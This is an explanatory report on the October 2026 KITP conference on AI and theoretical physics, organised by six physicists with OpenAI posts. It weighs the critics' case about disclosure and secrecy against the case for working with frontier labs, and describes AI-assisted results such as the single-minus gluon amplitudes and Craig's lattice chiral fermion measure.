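# The October 2026 KITP conference on AI for physics and its ties to OpenAI

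## The conference and how its link to OpenAI became public

The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) at the University of California, Santa Barbara, hosted "Intermediate-Scale AI for Physics", an invitation-only conference on artificial intelligence and theoretical physics, in the week ending Friday 23 October 2026. The conference's stated aim was to get theorists talking to one another and to the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models (here OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). Six physicists organised it. In early November Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, reported on his blog that all six worked for OpenAI, one as an employee and five as visiting scientists, meaning academics who work at a company for a limited time, usually while keeping a university post. His source was the opening talk, in which Nathaniel Craig, one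 of the six, told the audience about the OpenAI posts and added that "this is not an OpenAI program".

Theorists had plenty of reason to think about AI that autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189* (2026) that OpenAI had published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics earlier in October. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026), Dan Kagan-Kans reported that Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, had credited an Anthropic model in recent papers. All seven interviewees said AI was beginning to transform their field.

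### KITP and how it chooses its meetings

KITP has only a small permanent staff of scientists. It mainly hosts visiting physicists in Santa Barbara, giving them housing, blackboards and time to work. It began in 1979 with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic research. KITP's *2025 Annual Report*, which the director, Lars Bildsten, introduced in July 2026, lists 13 programs, 10 conferences and about 1,500 in-person visitors for the year. More than 40% of visitors come from outside the United States.

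A KITP program lasts one to four months and leaves much of the day unscheduled. A conference lasts four days, usually falls within a program, and has 35 to 40 talks for 50 to 100 people. Programs are selective, and graduate students can join one only if their advisers take part, but anyone can register for a conference. KITP films and posts nearly every talk from both, normally within two hours of the talk's end. Speakers can ask to have unpublished slides or confidential remarks cut. The online archive goes back to 1997 and holds more than 23,000 talks.

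The NSF supplied $3.9 million (63%) of KITP's $6.15 million operating income in 2024–25. Three private foundations (Heising-Simons, Moore and Simons) supplied another $2.1 million, and individual donors about $150,000. The Simons Foundation's *2026 Targeted Grants to Institutes Announced* (2026) also lists KITP as a recipient. Who paid for the October 2026 conference is not public. KITP's annual report names no frontier lab among its donors, but this is weak evidence about the conference because the donor lists include some anonymous donors and end on 30 June 2025, almost sixteen months before it took place.

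KITP's ordinary process for choosing programs is slow. *Submit a Program Pre-Proposal* sets out the steps for the 2027–28 season. Organisers had to submit a one-page outline by 17 October 2025, naming three or four coordinators and about twenty possible invitees. One of eight subfield committees, such as Elementary Particles or Gravity, reviews the outline first and may pass it on to another. The committees look for a timely theme and for coordinators willing to recruit "an expansive group of applicants". Organisers hear by early January whether to write a full proposal, and the 17-member international advisory board makes its preliminary decisions in February. If the calendar was the same a year earlier, a program for October 2026 would have needed an outline by October 2024.

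KITP also has a "rapid response" scheme for sudden advances, which the Kavli Foundation co-sponsors. According to KITP's *Submit a Workshop Proposal*, organisers can apply at any time, get an answer within weeks and open the workshop within about six months. The workshops run for one to three weeks with 10 to 30 participants. Past examples include one in 2012 on identifying the Higgs boson, which was discovered that year, and one in 2017 on the first observed merger of two neutron stars.

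The route the October 2026 conference took is also not public. A week-long meeting with an invited list looks much more like a rapid-response workshop than a KITP conference that anybody can join. If it was a rapid-response workshop, the proposal probably dates from April 2026 or later. A commenter on Woit's blog wrote, without giving a source, that the organisers had put it together quickly and skipped the usual two-year wait. The two years do match KITP's calendar. Using the fast route for AI would not be irregular, since a proposal written in 2024 would have been badly out of date by the time of the conference.

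KITP has a director, a deputy and a handful of permanent members. The permanent members are all physics professors at Santa Barbara, and the director consults them on day-to-day running. Local leaders also choose programs and conferences jointly with the advisory board. David Gross, a former director, is a permanent member. OpenAI put him in charge of assessing its Yang-Mills material a few days after the conference ended. Nathaniel Craig is also a permanent member, so he was part of the host institution's leadership while also being a visiting scientist at OpenAI. It is unknown whether he had any part in KITP's decision to host the conference.

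Craig had also been a coordinator of an ordinary KITP program, "What is Particle Theory?", which ran for fourteen weeks in early 2025. It had 133 participants and 107 talks, and the highest attendance of the programs that KITP reviews in its annual report.

KITP had already run a program on AI before the October 2026 conference, "Generative AI for High and Low Energy Physics", in late 2025. It has put the program's schedule online, with videos of talks on subjects such as machine learning for quantum systems and the use of AI agents in large simulations. On 11 December 2025 the participants also discussed how AI was affecting research and teaching in physics. *Discussion summary* (2026), which came out the following May, records their opinions and expresses the hope that other departments will use it to start their own discussions.

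### Woit and his blog

Nearly everything outsiders know about the October conference has come through Peter Woit, who works in Columbia's mathematics department and has written a textbook on quantum theory and group representations. Physicists know him mainly as a critic of string theory, the attempt to describe all particles and forces, including gravity, in terms of tiny vibrating strings. In his book *Not Even Wrong* (2006), and on the blog of the same name that he has kept for more than twenty years, he argues that string theory has never produced a prediction that an experiment could test, and that the field has used publicity to cover for this. One of the blog's standing categories, "This Week's Hype", had more than 150 posts by November 2026.

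Several of the conference's organisers, including Andrew Strominger, Eva Silverstein and Xi Yin, made their names in or near string theory, a field Woit had criticised long before the conference. He also has a low opinion of how theorists are likely to use AI. In *Some Notes on AI*, he wrote that fundamental theory had been stuck for a long time and that much of its research consisted of "ever-more irrelevant calculations", which AI agents would probably soon do better than people. He admitted in the same post that he was largely trying to avoid learning the details of what was going on in AI, and that his opinions on it were not "grounded in any expertise".

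The blog is hosted on the web server of Columbia's mathematics department, but it carries a notice that its opinions are the author's own, not those of the university or the department.

None of this makes Woit wrong about the conference. Some of his claims report what a speaker said on a video that KITP has posted, or how a public schedule labels a session. Anyone can check those, and he would risk his reputation by inventing them. Others are guesses about what the organisers knew and why they kept quiet. In a follow-up from about 19 November, *Getting Access* (2026), he also passed on "odd things" he had been hearing, without naming his sources.

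### What the conference was for and what happened there

KITP's description of the event, *Intermediate-Scale AI for Physics*, consists of a title, six names and two sentences. KITP gives as the reason for the event that frontier AI models have recently gained unprecedented abilities in mathematics, and that these abilities are starting to extend to physics, which brings both challenges and opportunities. It describes the purpose as "constructive dialogue" among theoretical physicists and between them and the frontier labs. KITP calls the event a program, although it lasted only a week, and does not explain what "intermediate-scale" means.

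The two halves of the purpose conflict slightly, because physicists who want to work out among themselves how to deal with the frontier labs may not want the labs present. The organisers seem to have run into this problem, since the schedule marked some sessions "academics only". Woit wrote in *Getting Access* that he had learned the reason, which was that many participants feared people connected to the labs would take their ideas and exploit them with computing power and models that the participants could not use themselves. His account is second-hand, and he gave no number. But the label does show that the organisers kept company staff out of part of the conference.

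The six names on KITP's page are Nathaniel Craig, Xiao-Liang Qi, Dan Roberts, Eva Silverstein, Andrew Strominger and Xi Yin. Craig is a particle theorist at Santa Barbara. Qi and Silverstein made their careers at Stanford, where Qi worked on condensed matter and quantum information and Silverstein on string theory and cosmology. Strominger, best known for his work on black holes, is a professor at Harvard, where Yin has also taught. Roberts trained as a theoretical physicist, moved into AI research and co-wrote a book on the theory of deep learning. He is the only full employee of OpenAI among the six. The page lists no university or company affiliations for any of them.

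The public description of the sessions comes from Woit, who relied on the schedule and videos that KITP eventually posted. The conference had talks by single speakers and two kinds of group session: "panels", which KITP recorded, and "discussions", which it did not. Craig told the audience at the start that KITP policy was not to record discussions. The sessions on how theoretical physics and the frontier labs should deal with each other, which the schedule called the "theoretical physics/frontier lab interface", were the closest to the conference's stated purpose. They were discussions, so there is no public recording of them.

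Woit named no speaker other than Craig and did not say what anyone argued about physics or AI. He focused on who had organised the week and how much of it the public could see. His account is therefore a poor guide to whether the talks were good or whether they favoured OpenAI. A fair judgement of either would have to start from the recordings.

According to Woit, Craig briefly explained in his introduction that all six organisers were now working for OpenAI, said that the program was not OpenAI's, and went on to the arrangements for recording. Woit added that, as far as he could tell, nobody had publicly mentioned the connection anywhere else.

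### How the link came to light

Outsiders could have learned very little about the conference before it took place. KITP's page was online by 9 September, when a search index held a copy with the same wording as today. Woit later checked a pre-conference copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and found no speakers, schedule or way to register. As far as he could tell, the event had also never appeared on KITP's list of forthcoming conferences.

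Parts of the OpenAI connection were already public. Woit had mentioned on his blog, in a post about a new AI result in particle theory, that Craig had a one-year visiting position at OpenAI. *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), published in the Harvard Gazette eight months before the conference, described Strominger's work with the company. It reported that Alex Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's who had gone to work at OpenAI, invited him there in January 2026 to try a hard problem on an unreleased internal model. The problem concerned gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and Strominger had been stuck on it. A publicly available model proposed an answer, and the unreleased one proved it after running for 12 hours. Strominger, Lupsasca and two other physicists spent a week checking the calculation by hand and then published it, with Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice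 president, also a co-author.

The article presents Strominger as a guest and collaborator of OpenAI and does not mention a post there. Together, the article and Woit's aside about Craig showed that two of the six organisers had ties to the company, and Roberts's job there made three. In November it emerged that the other three also had posts there, so none of the organisers came from outside OpenAI.

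The conference ended on Friday 23 October. On Monday 26 October OpenAI announced that its models had proved the mathematical existence of Yang-Mills theory, the family of quantum field theories that describes the strong and weak nuclear forces. Woit wrote about the announcement the next day and mentioned KITP at the end of his post. He wrote that the week-long program there on AI and particle theory "must have been a rather odd event", with some people present who knew what OpenAI was about to announce and could not talk about it. He expected videos at some point. He did not yet mention who employed the organisers.

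One of Woit's readers complained in the comments that the participant list and schedule were secret. Another doubted that the videos would ever appear, called it unacceptable for KITP to host such an event "in these times", and suggested that Craig might come and explain. Woit replied that a knowledgeable source had told him KITP would post the talks and panels but not the discussions, in line with its usual policy, and that a staff member's vacation had caused the delay. The wait was still long for KITP, which normally posts recordings within two hours.

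The schedule and some of the videos appeared about ten days after the conference closed, and Woit published his report the same day. That was 2 or 3 November, since he wrote that the conference was "the week before last" and published the report before a post he wrote on the morning after the US midterm elections of 3 November.

Craig told the participants about the organisers' positions at OpenAI in the opening session, and Woit learned of them from the recording KITP put on its website. People who weren't there could find out only by watching the recording after the conference, because KITP's page didn't mention the positions and Woit found no other public mention of them. Whether that was adequate disclosure depends on whom one thinks the organisers owed it to. The participants could take the positions into account during the conference, though perhaps not when they accepted their invitations,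 and nothing public shows what those invitations said.

Woit wrote about the conference again in November, in *Getting Access*, which included the "academics only" explanation and reported that the conference had led to a small group of US theorists seeking preferred access to the frontier labs' models. As of early December 2026, no established news organisation appears to have reported on the organisers' positions at OpenAI, and neither KITP nor OpenAI appears to have commented on them, apart from what Craig said in his introduction. A few days after Woit published the post about the conference, it had one comment, while the one about the Yang-Mills announcement had 43.

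## The case against the conference and the case for it

The critics have put most of their case in writing, in Woit's posts and the comments under them, while the defenders have published almost nothing. Craig's few sentences in the opening talk and KITP's two-sentence description are the only known public statements about the conference from its organisers or hosts. Roberts, Qi, Silverstein, Strominger, Yin, KITP's director and the named participants do not appear to have discussed it in public. A full defence therefore has to draw on what some of them have said about AI and physics in general and, where they have said nothing relevant, on what they could reasonably say.

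### The case against

No critic has set out the whole argument in one place. Put together, the complaints come to roughly this:

1. KITP runs largely on public money, and physicists expect its meetings to serve the whole field. (The critics take this for granted.)
2. The conference was partly about how physicists should deal with the frontier labs, and all six organisers worked for one of those labs. (Woit, relying on Craig's talk.)
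3. People who work for a company should not be the only ones running their field's discussion of how to deal with it. (A reconstruction. Woit implies it but does not state it as a principle.)
4. Physicists could attend only by invitation, and those who weren't there cannot hear the sessions on relations with the labs. (Woit.)
5. When a small group of insiders handles such matters in private, the insiders and the company benefit and everyone else loses their say. (A commenter on Woit's blog, slightly expanded.)
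6. So KITP should not have hosted the conference on these terms. (Another commenter. Woit called the event odd and a mystery, but his post about it does not go this far.)

The argument depends most on the claim about people who work for a company. It can hold even if everyone acted in good faith. Scientific journals ask authors to declare their financial ties because a tie can affect their judgement without their noticing. Woit says he normally objects to explaining scientists' behaviour by their pay, but he made an exception here because he thought the sums were so large.

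The commenters disagree about how much was at stake. The one who complained of a field "contracting" around insiders thought the arrangement would help the insiders and OpenAI in the short run, since only insiders can confer status in high-energy theory, but would change nothing in the long run. The one who called KITP's behaviour unacceptable thought the conversations would probably shape the future of theoretical science, and that everyone else needed to hear them to prepare. The second view makes for a much stronger complaint, because being kept out did little harm if nothing important happened there.

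Woit was making a broader argument about publicity months before the conference. In *End of Civilization News* (June 2026), he asked why AI companies were spending so much on obscure mathematical problems of little practical value. His answer was that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of about a trillion dollars, and that hundreds of billions depended on whose technology looked better. He saw the hiring of prominent mathematicians and physicists as part of the same effort. By November, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), he was arguing that theorists should help stop OpenAI's "hype campaign" and that joining it was "a terrible idea".

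This fits the Yang-Mills announcement better than it fits the conference. A company that wanted to borrow KITP's prestige would presumably have wanted its involvement known, but KITP's page did not mention OpenAI. Critics could reply that OpenAI may have gained goodwill among the theorists in the room, which needs no publicity, but nobody has produced evidence for this.

A dispute at Caltech the same month shows the difference disclosure makes. Caltech was due to start hosting a "Mathathon" on 30 October, at which participants would try to solve open research problems by prompting AI models, with $2 million in credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) objected that the companies treated mathematics as an advertising opportunity and would leave mathematicians to check the results unpaid. Critics could object before the event because they knew who was supplying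 the credits, while physicists outside the KITP conference had no chance to object beforehand.

Some scientists would object to any meeting of this kind. In *Would you invite a see-through Trojan horse into your home?*, a newsletter published five days after the conference, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein (2026) compared AI to a Trojan horse and gave this as the reason for not using "technofascist AI", the newsletter's term. Better disclosure or more cameras would not have done much to satisfy anyone who agrees. Woit does not share this objection. When Witten credited an Anthropic model with technical help on a paper about lattice gauge theory, Woit called it encouraging to see AI help "a great talent do even better".

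### The case for

The defence could run as follows:

1. AI models can now do serious work in theoretical physics, so the labs' decisions will change the field whether or not physicists have a say in them. (KITP's description covers the models' growing abilities. The rest is a reconstruction.)
2. To influence the labs, physicists have to deal with them, and those who have worked inside one know best what to ask for. (A reconstruction, though KITP's stated aim of "constructive dialogue" points this way.)
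3. The organisers are leading theorists who were acting for their field. (Craig said that the program was not OpenAI's. The rest is a reconstruction.)
4. People speak more frankly when nobody is recording them. (A reconstruction.)
5. KITP followed its usual policy in not recording discussions. (Craig.)
6. So KITP was right to host the conference and to keep parts of it private. (A reconstruction.)

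The claim about the models' abilities is very well supported. Kagan-Kans describes a test of 50 unpublished problems that Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, built with colleagues. Each problem would take a top physicist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for an average of under $3 each, and found errors in several of the human answers. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin wrote one of the faulty answers. Each day, he now gives Astra one of his old papers to check, and it has comments on nearly all of them.

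Two of the organisers have explained in public why they work with such models. Strominger was sceptical at first. When Lupsasca, his former student, left academia for OpenAI, Strominger told him that physics needed him more than Silicon Valley did, according to the Harvard Gazette. After an unreleased OpenAI model solved his gluon problem, Strominger said that AI would let physicists do more but that "we have to retool", as good scientists always must.

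Craig made a more theoretical case in a March talk at a mathematics institute at UCLA. In the abstract for *Reasoning AIccelerators for High Energy Physics*, Craig (2026) compared reasoning models to particle accelerators. He argued that breakthroughs in the field often come from new kinds of data, which accelerators have traditionally supplied. He said models could now generate "theoretical data" and help interpret both theory and experiment. He proposed six goals for them and demonstrated an AI agent that interprets results from particle colliders.

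Craig has since acted on this by using GPT-6 Astra to write a 123-page paper on how to put chiral fermions (particles such as electrons, whose left- and right-handed forms feel the weak force differently) on a lattice, a grid that stands in for continuous spacetime. He called the model "essential to this result". In *AI and Chiral Fermions* (2026), Woit found it interesting that Craig had used AI to work on an important problem outside his usual expertise, and noted how much human effort had gone into the text. But he thought earlier researchers had dropped this approach for good reason and that AI was unlikely to make it work. So he and Craig disagree about what AI can do for the deepest problems, but not about whether physicists should use it.

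If Craig's comparison is right, physicists have an obvious reason to talk to the companies that own the models. But the comparison also suggests an objection, because the big particle accelerators are mostly public facilities where outside scientists can compete openly for time, while the frontier labs have no obligation to run their models that way.

Evidence is mixed on whether scientists gain influence over the labs by dealing with them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), which announced the Yang-Mills result, said that feedback from academics was changing how the company released its results, and that outside experts had advised a different release strategy for each of that day's three discoveries. But the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of mathematicians who advise OpenAI on releasing results,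 had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models, and about a week later OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model. OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice. Woit, on the blog page headed *First Concrete Evidence for String Theory* (2026), said the company had ignored the advice completely. His criticism may be too harsh, because OpenAI had probably done most of the testing before AGMAI made the request.

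People have also influenced the labs without any private meeting. Matt von Hippel, who used to work on scattering amplitudes (the quantities physicists use to calculate the odds of different outcomes when particles collide), publicly challenged AI companies to solve one of that field's major unsolved problems. One of his examples was a calculation in a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force, to a precision known as nine loops. According to Woit's account in *First Concrete Evidence for String Theory*, Anthropic took up the challenge, its model Claude produced an answer for one to two thousand dollars, and the physicist Lance Dixon validated it. Public criticism also seems to have influenced the "shepherds", the five physicists whom OpenAI asked to assess and release its Yang-Mills material. They cited "a good deal of controversy" when they released what they had been holding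 back, in a statement quoted by Woit in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026). Physicists probably do need to talk to the labs, but it is much less clear that they need to do so in private.

The defence of the organisers has a similar gap, since it doesn't explain why all six had ties to the same lab when the conference was supposed to be about the frontier labs in general. People who know the labs from inside are useful at such a meeting, and it might be hard to find well-informed theorists with no tie to any lab. Even Karch, who isn't on OpenAI's staff, gets an expensive ChatGPT subscription from the company for free. These are reasons to have some organisers with ties to a lab, but including one from Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and one or two theorists with no company post, would have answered much of the criticism.

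The argument about frankness is stronger than the critics allow, because academics had recent reasons to be careful around the labs. According to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, accused OpenAI in September of pressing him not to credit a collaborator who worked for Anthropic. He also said that a parallel effort at OpenAI had built on the pair's work before it was public. A physicist who had read this might well refuse to describe a half-finished idea in front of company staff or on a public video. This worry reportedly led to the "academics only" sessions, although it is unknown whether the organisers who were visiting scientists at OpenAI counted as academics and stayed in the room.

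Still, frankness only justifies keeping people's remarks private, not leaving the organisers' company positions off KITP's page or withholding the schedule until after the conference. It also doesn't rule out publishing an account of what people said, as participants in KITP's 2025 program on AI did with their *Discussion summary*. No such summary of the October discussions appears to exist.

### Working with the labs on open terms

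Many scientists accept AI, and even advise the companies that make it, but want the work done in public. AGMAI is the clearest example. When OpenAI gave its Yang-Mills proof only to the shepherds, AGMAI called for its immediate release. In a statement quoted the next morning by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, the group expressed "great respect" for the scientists involved but insisted that understanding should develop "in the open, with everyone given the same access". A large group of prominent theorists later also criticised the withholding of such results.

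In an open letter that Mint reported in September, 25 leading mathematicians made a similar argument. They wrote that AI could enhance and speed up real mathematical understanding, but warned that a rush of announcements left no time to write results up properly or credit earlier work. They thought that whether mathematics gained or suffered would depend largely on the people who control the technology.

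The practical argument for openness is that outsiders find mistakes. In September OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The release included a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Within a month a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge had shown that the Lean version did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thought the Lean code contained a correct solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. Outsiders could not have found the mismatch if OpenAI had withheld either version.

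Neither AGMAI nor the 25 mathematicians appear to have commented on the KITP conference. Their position would probably allow KITP to invite the labs and have OpenAI's visiting scientists help organise the conference, provided that KITP listed those scientists' posts in advance and someone published a record of the sessions on relations with the labs. This seems the most reasonable position, because it keeps the good parts of the defence and would have taken the organisers very little effort.

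How serious the remaining complaints are depends on four questions of fact. The first is whether OpenAI had any part in the conference beyond its ties to the organisers, such as paying for it or choosing who came. The second is whether KITP closed off more of this conference than it does of its other meetings. The third, which the two sides dispute, is what the organisers knew about the coming Yang-Mills announcement and whether they kept quiet to help OpenAI. The fourth is whether the conference helped a small group of physicists get better access to the strongest models than everyone else.

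## Whether it was an OpenAI event

The only certain involvement is that OpenAI's people ran the KITP conference, because Craig told the audience about the organisers' posts. He added that the program was not OpenAI's, presumably meaning that the company did not pay for the conference, choose the organisers, or decide who came and what they talked about.

OpenAI puts its name on some scientific meetings. In March 2026 it worked with UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM), where Craig spoke that month, on a one-day event about AI in mathematics and theoretical physics. IPAM's *Accelerating Math and Theoretical Physics with AI* (2026) begins by naming OpenAI as a collaborator. OpenAI's listing of the event had both organisations in its title and advertised a livestream. Nothing on KITP's page resembles this, so OpenAI's part in the October conference was probably much smaller.

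### Money, organisers and agenda

KITP has not said who paid for the conference, but by a rough estimate it hardly needed a sponsor. KITP's yearly operating income is about $4,000 per in-person visitor, and many visitors stay for weeks. A week for 50 people would therefore probably cost less than $200,000, and the Kavli Foundation would have covered some of that if the conference was a rapid-response workshop. So OpenAI may well have paid none of the running costs, though the estimate doesn't prove this. It presumably paid for some of the organisers' time, since Roberts is on its staff.

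There is also no evidence that OpenAI chose the organisers. People who want to run a KITP meeting normally propose it themselves. Chance is unlikely to explain why six organisers have posts at the same lab, but old friendships could explain much of it. Strominger supervised the Harvard doctorates of both Yin and Alex Lupsasca, the physicist who invited Strominger to OpenAI.

The little that is known about the agenda is weak evidence against company control. By Woit's count, an OpenAI employee gave only one of the single-speaker talks, and a company running the event is unlikely to have scheduled "academics only" sessions. The guest list is harder to judge. The organisers presumably drew it up, and no public document shows whether anyone else at OpenAI saw it. They could also have favoured the company without being told to, by inviting people they knew through it or leaving out topics awkward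 for it. The recordings and a list of participants would be the best evidence of whether they did.

### When the six joined

The overlap means less if the organisers proposed the conference before joining OpenAI than if six of them already worked there when they proposed a meeting on how physicists should deal with companies like theirs. KITP has not published the date of the proposal, and only some of their start dates at OpenAI are public.

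| Organiser | University and field | Post at OpenAI | Known work involving its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathaniel Craig | UC Santa Barbara; particle theory | Visiting scientist, for one year | Paper on chiral fermions |
| Xiao-Liang Qi | Stanford; condensed matter and quantum information | Visiting scientist, dates not public | Discussed Craig's paper with him |
| Dan Roberts | No current university post known; theory of deep learning | Employee | Encouraged Craig's project |
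| Eva Silverstein | Stanford; string theory and cosmology | Visiting scientist, dates not public | Discussed Craig's paper with him |
| Andrew Strominger | Harvard; black holes and quantum gravity | Visiting scientist, dates not public | Paper on gluon amplitudes |
| Xi Yin | Harvard; string theory and quantum field theory | Visiting scientist, June to 3 November 2026 | Textbook on quantum field theory |

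Yin's dates are the clearest. He joined OpenAI in June and announced on 3 November that it was his last day, according to *哈佛最年轻华人教授尹希Xi Yin，在加入OpenAI五个月后离职* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网). He thanked Roberts and Lupsasca, among others, and said he was leaving early to explore new directions. His announcement came eleven days after the conference ended and within about a day of Woit's post about the organisers. Nothing suggests that the post had anything to do with his leaving.

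Strominger's formal post probably began after his January visit. The paper from that visit lists Harvard as his only affiliation and thanks OpenAI for its "hospitality". Craig's one-year position was under way in October 2026, so it cannot have begun much before October 2025. His dealings with the company may go back at least to the spring. His October paper thanks Kevin Weil, the head of OpenAI's science team, for encouragement, and Weil had announced his resignation on 17 April, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot* (2026), though the two could have stayed in touch.

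OpenAI had other links to KITP by then. OpenAI's *How Researchers Are Using AI to Chase a New Physics* (March 2026) describes how physicists at KITP and Santa Barbara combined the company's models with collider software. One of them was Amalia Madden, a KITP postdoc.

If the proposal does date from April 2026 or later, the idea most likely came up among theorists who already worked at OpenAI or were about to. If this is right, Craig's remark was true in the sense that the company did not commission the conference, but the organisers' jobs at OpenAI were more than a coincidence.

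### What the organisers have done with OpenAI's models

Three of the visiting scientists have done substantial work with the models, so they have a scientific reason to be at OpenAI as well as a financial one.

Strominger's paper came first. It concerns scattering amplitudes for gluons when one gluon has negative helicity (roughly, it spins in the opposite sense to its motion) and the rest have positive helicity. Physicists usually took these "single-minus" amplitudes to be zero at tree level, the simplest approximation, which leaves out loops of virtual particles. In the standard argument, each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector, and a convenient choice of conventions makes the product of any two vanish. Each vector must then pair with a momentum, but the interactions supply at most n − 2 momenta, so the amplitude vanishes.

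In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) found a gap in this argument. The convenient choice fails for a special alignment of the particles, which they call "half-collinear". This alignment can occur with complex momenta or in a spacetime with two time dimensions, but not for real particles in ordinary spacetime. The formulas for this case quickly get longer as gluons are added, and the one for six gluons has 32 terms. For one region of this case, GPT-5.2 Pro guessed a rule that covers any number of gluons. Without its standard factors, the amplitude for n gluons is a product of n − 2 terms, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. An unreleased model then proved the rule.

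Lupsasca told the Harvard Gazette that this was the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Strominger was more careful, saying that the physicists might have found a trick the next day or never. According to the paper, the role of these amplitudes in the wider theory is still unclear. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, a paper by other specialists that appeared in August 2026, goes through the standard argument and then points to recent work on the half-collinear exception.

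Yin's project was much larger and less finished. Around the time he joined OpenAI, he was supervising GPT-5.5 as it wrote a textbook on quantum field theory. Woit reported on the blog page *Notes on Wick Rotation and Chiral Field Theories* (2026) that the version he downloaded in June was 3,527 pages long. He called it useless for learning the subject, though he thought experts might get something out of parts of it. His main criticism was that writing a good textbook means noticing when an explanation has become too complicated and starting again, which the model did not seem to do. Woit guessed that OpenAI was paying Yin to write the book. According to a later notice on the project's site, the public version was frozen and work would continue elsewhere.

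*A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) is the most ambitious of the three and addresses a decades-old problem in physics. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and three of the four forces, has no complete mathematical definition. Formulating it on a lattice would provide one, but the handedness of chiral fermions is very hard to reproduce there.

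The method Craig used, which builds on work by Martin Lüscher, can handle the handedness. The difficulty is then in the fermion measure, the rule for adding up all possible configurations of the matter particles. For each configuration of the force fields, the measure is fixed only up to a phase (a complex number of size one). A sensible theory needs phases that vary smoothly from one field configuration to the next, depend almost entirely on nearby points, and preserve gauge invariance, the principle that redescribing the fields doesn't change the physics.

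Lüscher solved this in the late 1990s for abelian theories, which include electromagnetism, partly by shrinking the force field gradually to zero. That fails for the more complicated fields of the weak and strong forces, because shrinking them can take them outside the range where the method works. Craig's alternative is to leave the field alone and refine the grid:

1. Reconstruct a smooth field from the values on the original grid, and sample it on grids with a third of the spacing, a ninth, and so on.
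2. Take the force field through a series of changes that ends where it began. The fermion states come back multiplied by a phase. Call it T₀ on the original grid, T₁ on the next one, and so on.
3. Compare neighbouring grids, which gives the ratios T₀/T₁, T₁/T₂ and so on. When these are multiplied together, everything in the middle cancels and leaves T₀/T_N, where N is the finest grid.
4. Show that T_N tends to 1 as the grid gets finer. The product of the ratios then tends to T₀, the phase that the measure has to correct for.

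The argument works only if the sum of all these comparisons converges. It does because of a cancellation among the particles' charges, which the Standard Model also needs to be consistent. Craig first proves the result for SU(5), a larger symmetry group that contains the Standard Model's, and then restricts it to the Standard Model. SU(5) came up again in the dispute over OpenAI's Yang-Mills announcement.

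He calls the result a "candidate" definition "of principle, rather than practice". Nobody could yet run a useful simulation with it, and it remains open whether the theory has a proper limit as the real grid spacing goes to zero.

According to the acknowledgements, Craig proposed the refinement strategy, which changed over several rounds of work with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts. He describes the final proof as led by Astra. He wrote some sections and extensively rewrote Astra's text in others. He and his colleagues proposed tests, including a check in Lean, and Astra carried them out. Craig also says human experts were essential, and thanks Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir for advice throughout the project. So Astra seems to have done most of the detailed mathematics, working from a physicist's plan.

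Woit described the result in *AI and Chiral Fermions* as "a modest advance over Lüscher". He had not tried to follow the details, so he was judging the paper's importance, not whether the proof is right. He counted nearly 60 other approaches to the problem among Craig's references, and only three papers in 25 years that had tried to extend Lüscher's approach. Whether or not the approach leads to further results, Craig seems to have been able to use the model to work in a field he would otherwise have needed years to enter.

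### Pay and the move to the labs

Woit thought it "very likely" that OpenAI was paying all six a lot of money. He cited a source that put the average compensation of an "L5 Research Scientist" at OpenAI at $1.45 million a year. He had also heard, from an unnamed person he considered reliable, of at least one package of $2 million a year for a research mathematician or physicist there.

Neither figure is evidence of what these six earn. The average is for one grade of employee, and five of the six are visitors. A visiting scientist might get a full salary, a part-time fee, or only expenses and access to the models, and none of them has said which. Pay at the labs also varies a lot. Celia Ford writes in Hashim's newsletter *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026) that median salaries for US professors of philosophy, political science and economics run from $80,000 to $124,000, and that an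 entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. That salary is still far below Woit's figures.

The six were part of a much wider movement of academics into AI companies. Lupsasca was the first to join OpenAI's science team, in October 2025, and kept his professorship at Vanderbilt University, according to Axios' *OpenAI hires black hole physicist in broader science push* (2025). OpenAI broke up that team in April 2026 and moved its work into other research groups, but academics kept joining the company. Weijie Su of the Wharton School joined in May during a sabbatical, and Yin joined in June. Ford lists economists and philosophers who had recently gone to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

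Ford suspected that access to the labs attracts these people even more than money does. She compared the situation to the revolving door between regulators and the companies they regulate, and pointed out that even the hope of a job at a lab can make an expert less willing to criticise it. If she is right, finding organisers without an OpenAI post would only partly have solved KITP's problem, since some might have wanted one. She conceded that universities have bad incentives of their own, and that people at the leading labs criticise their employers surprisingly openly.

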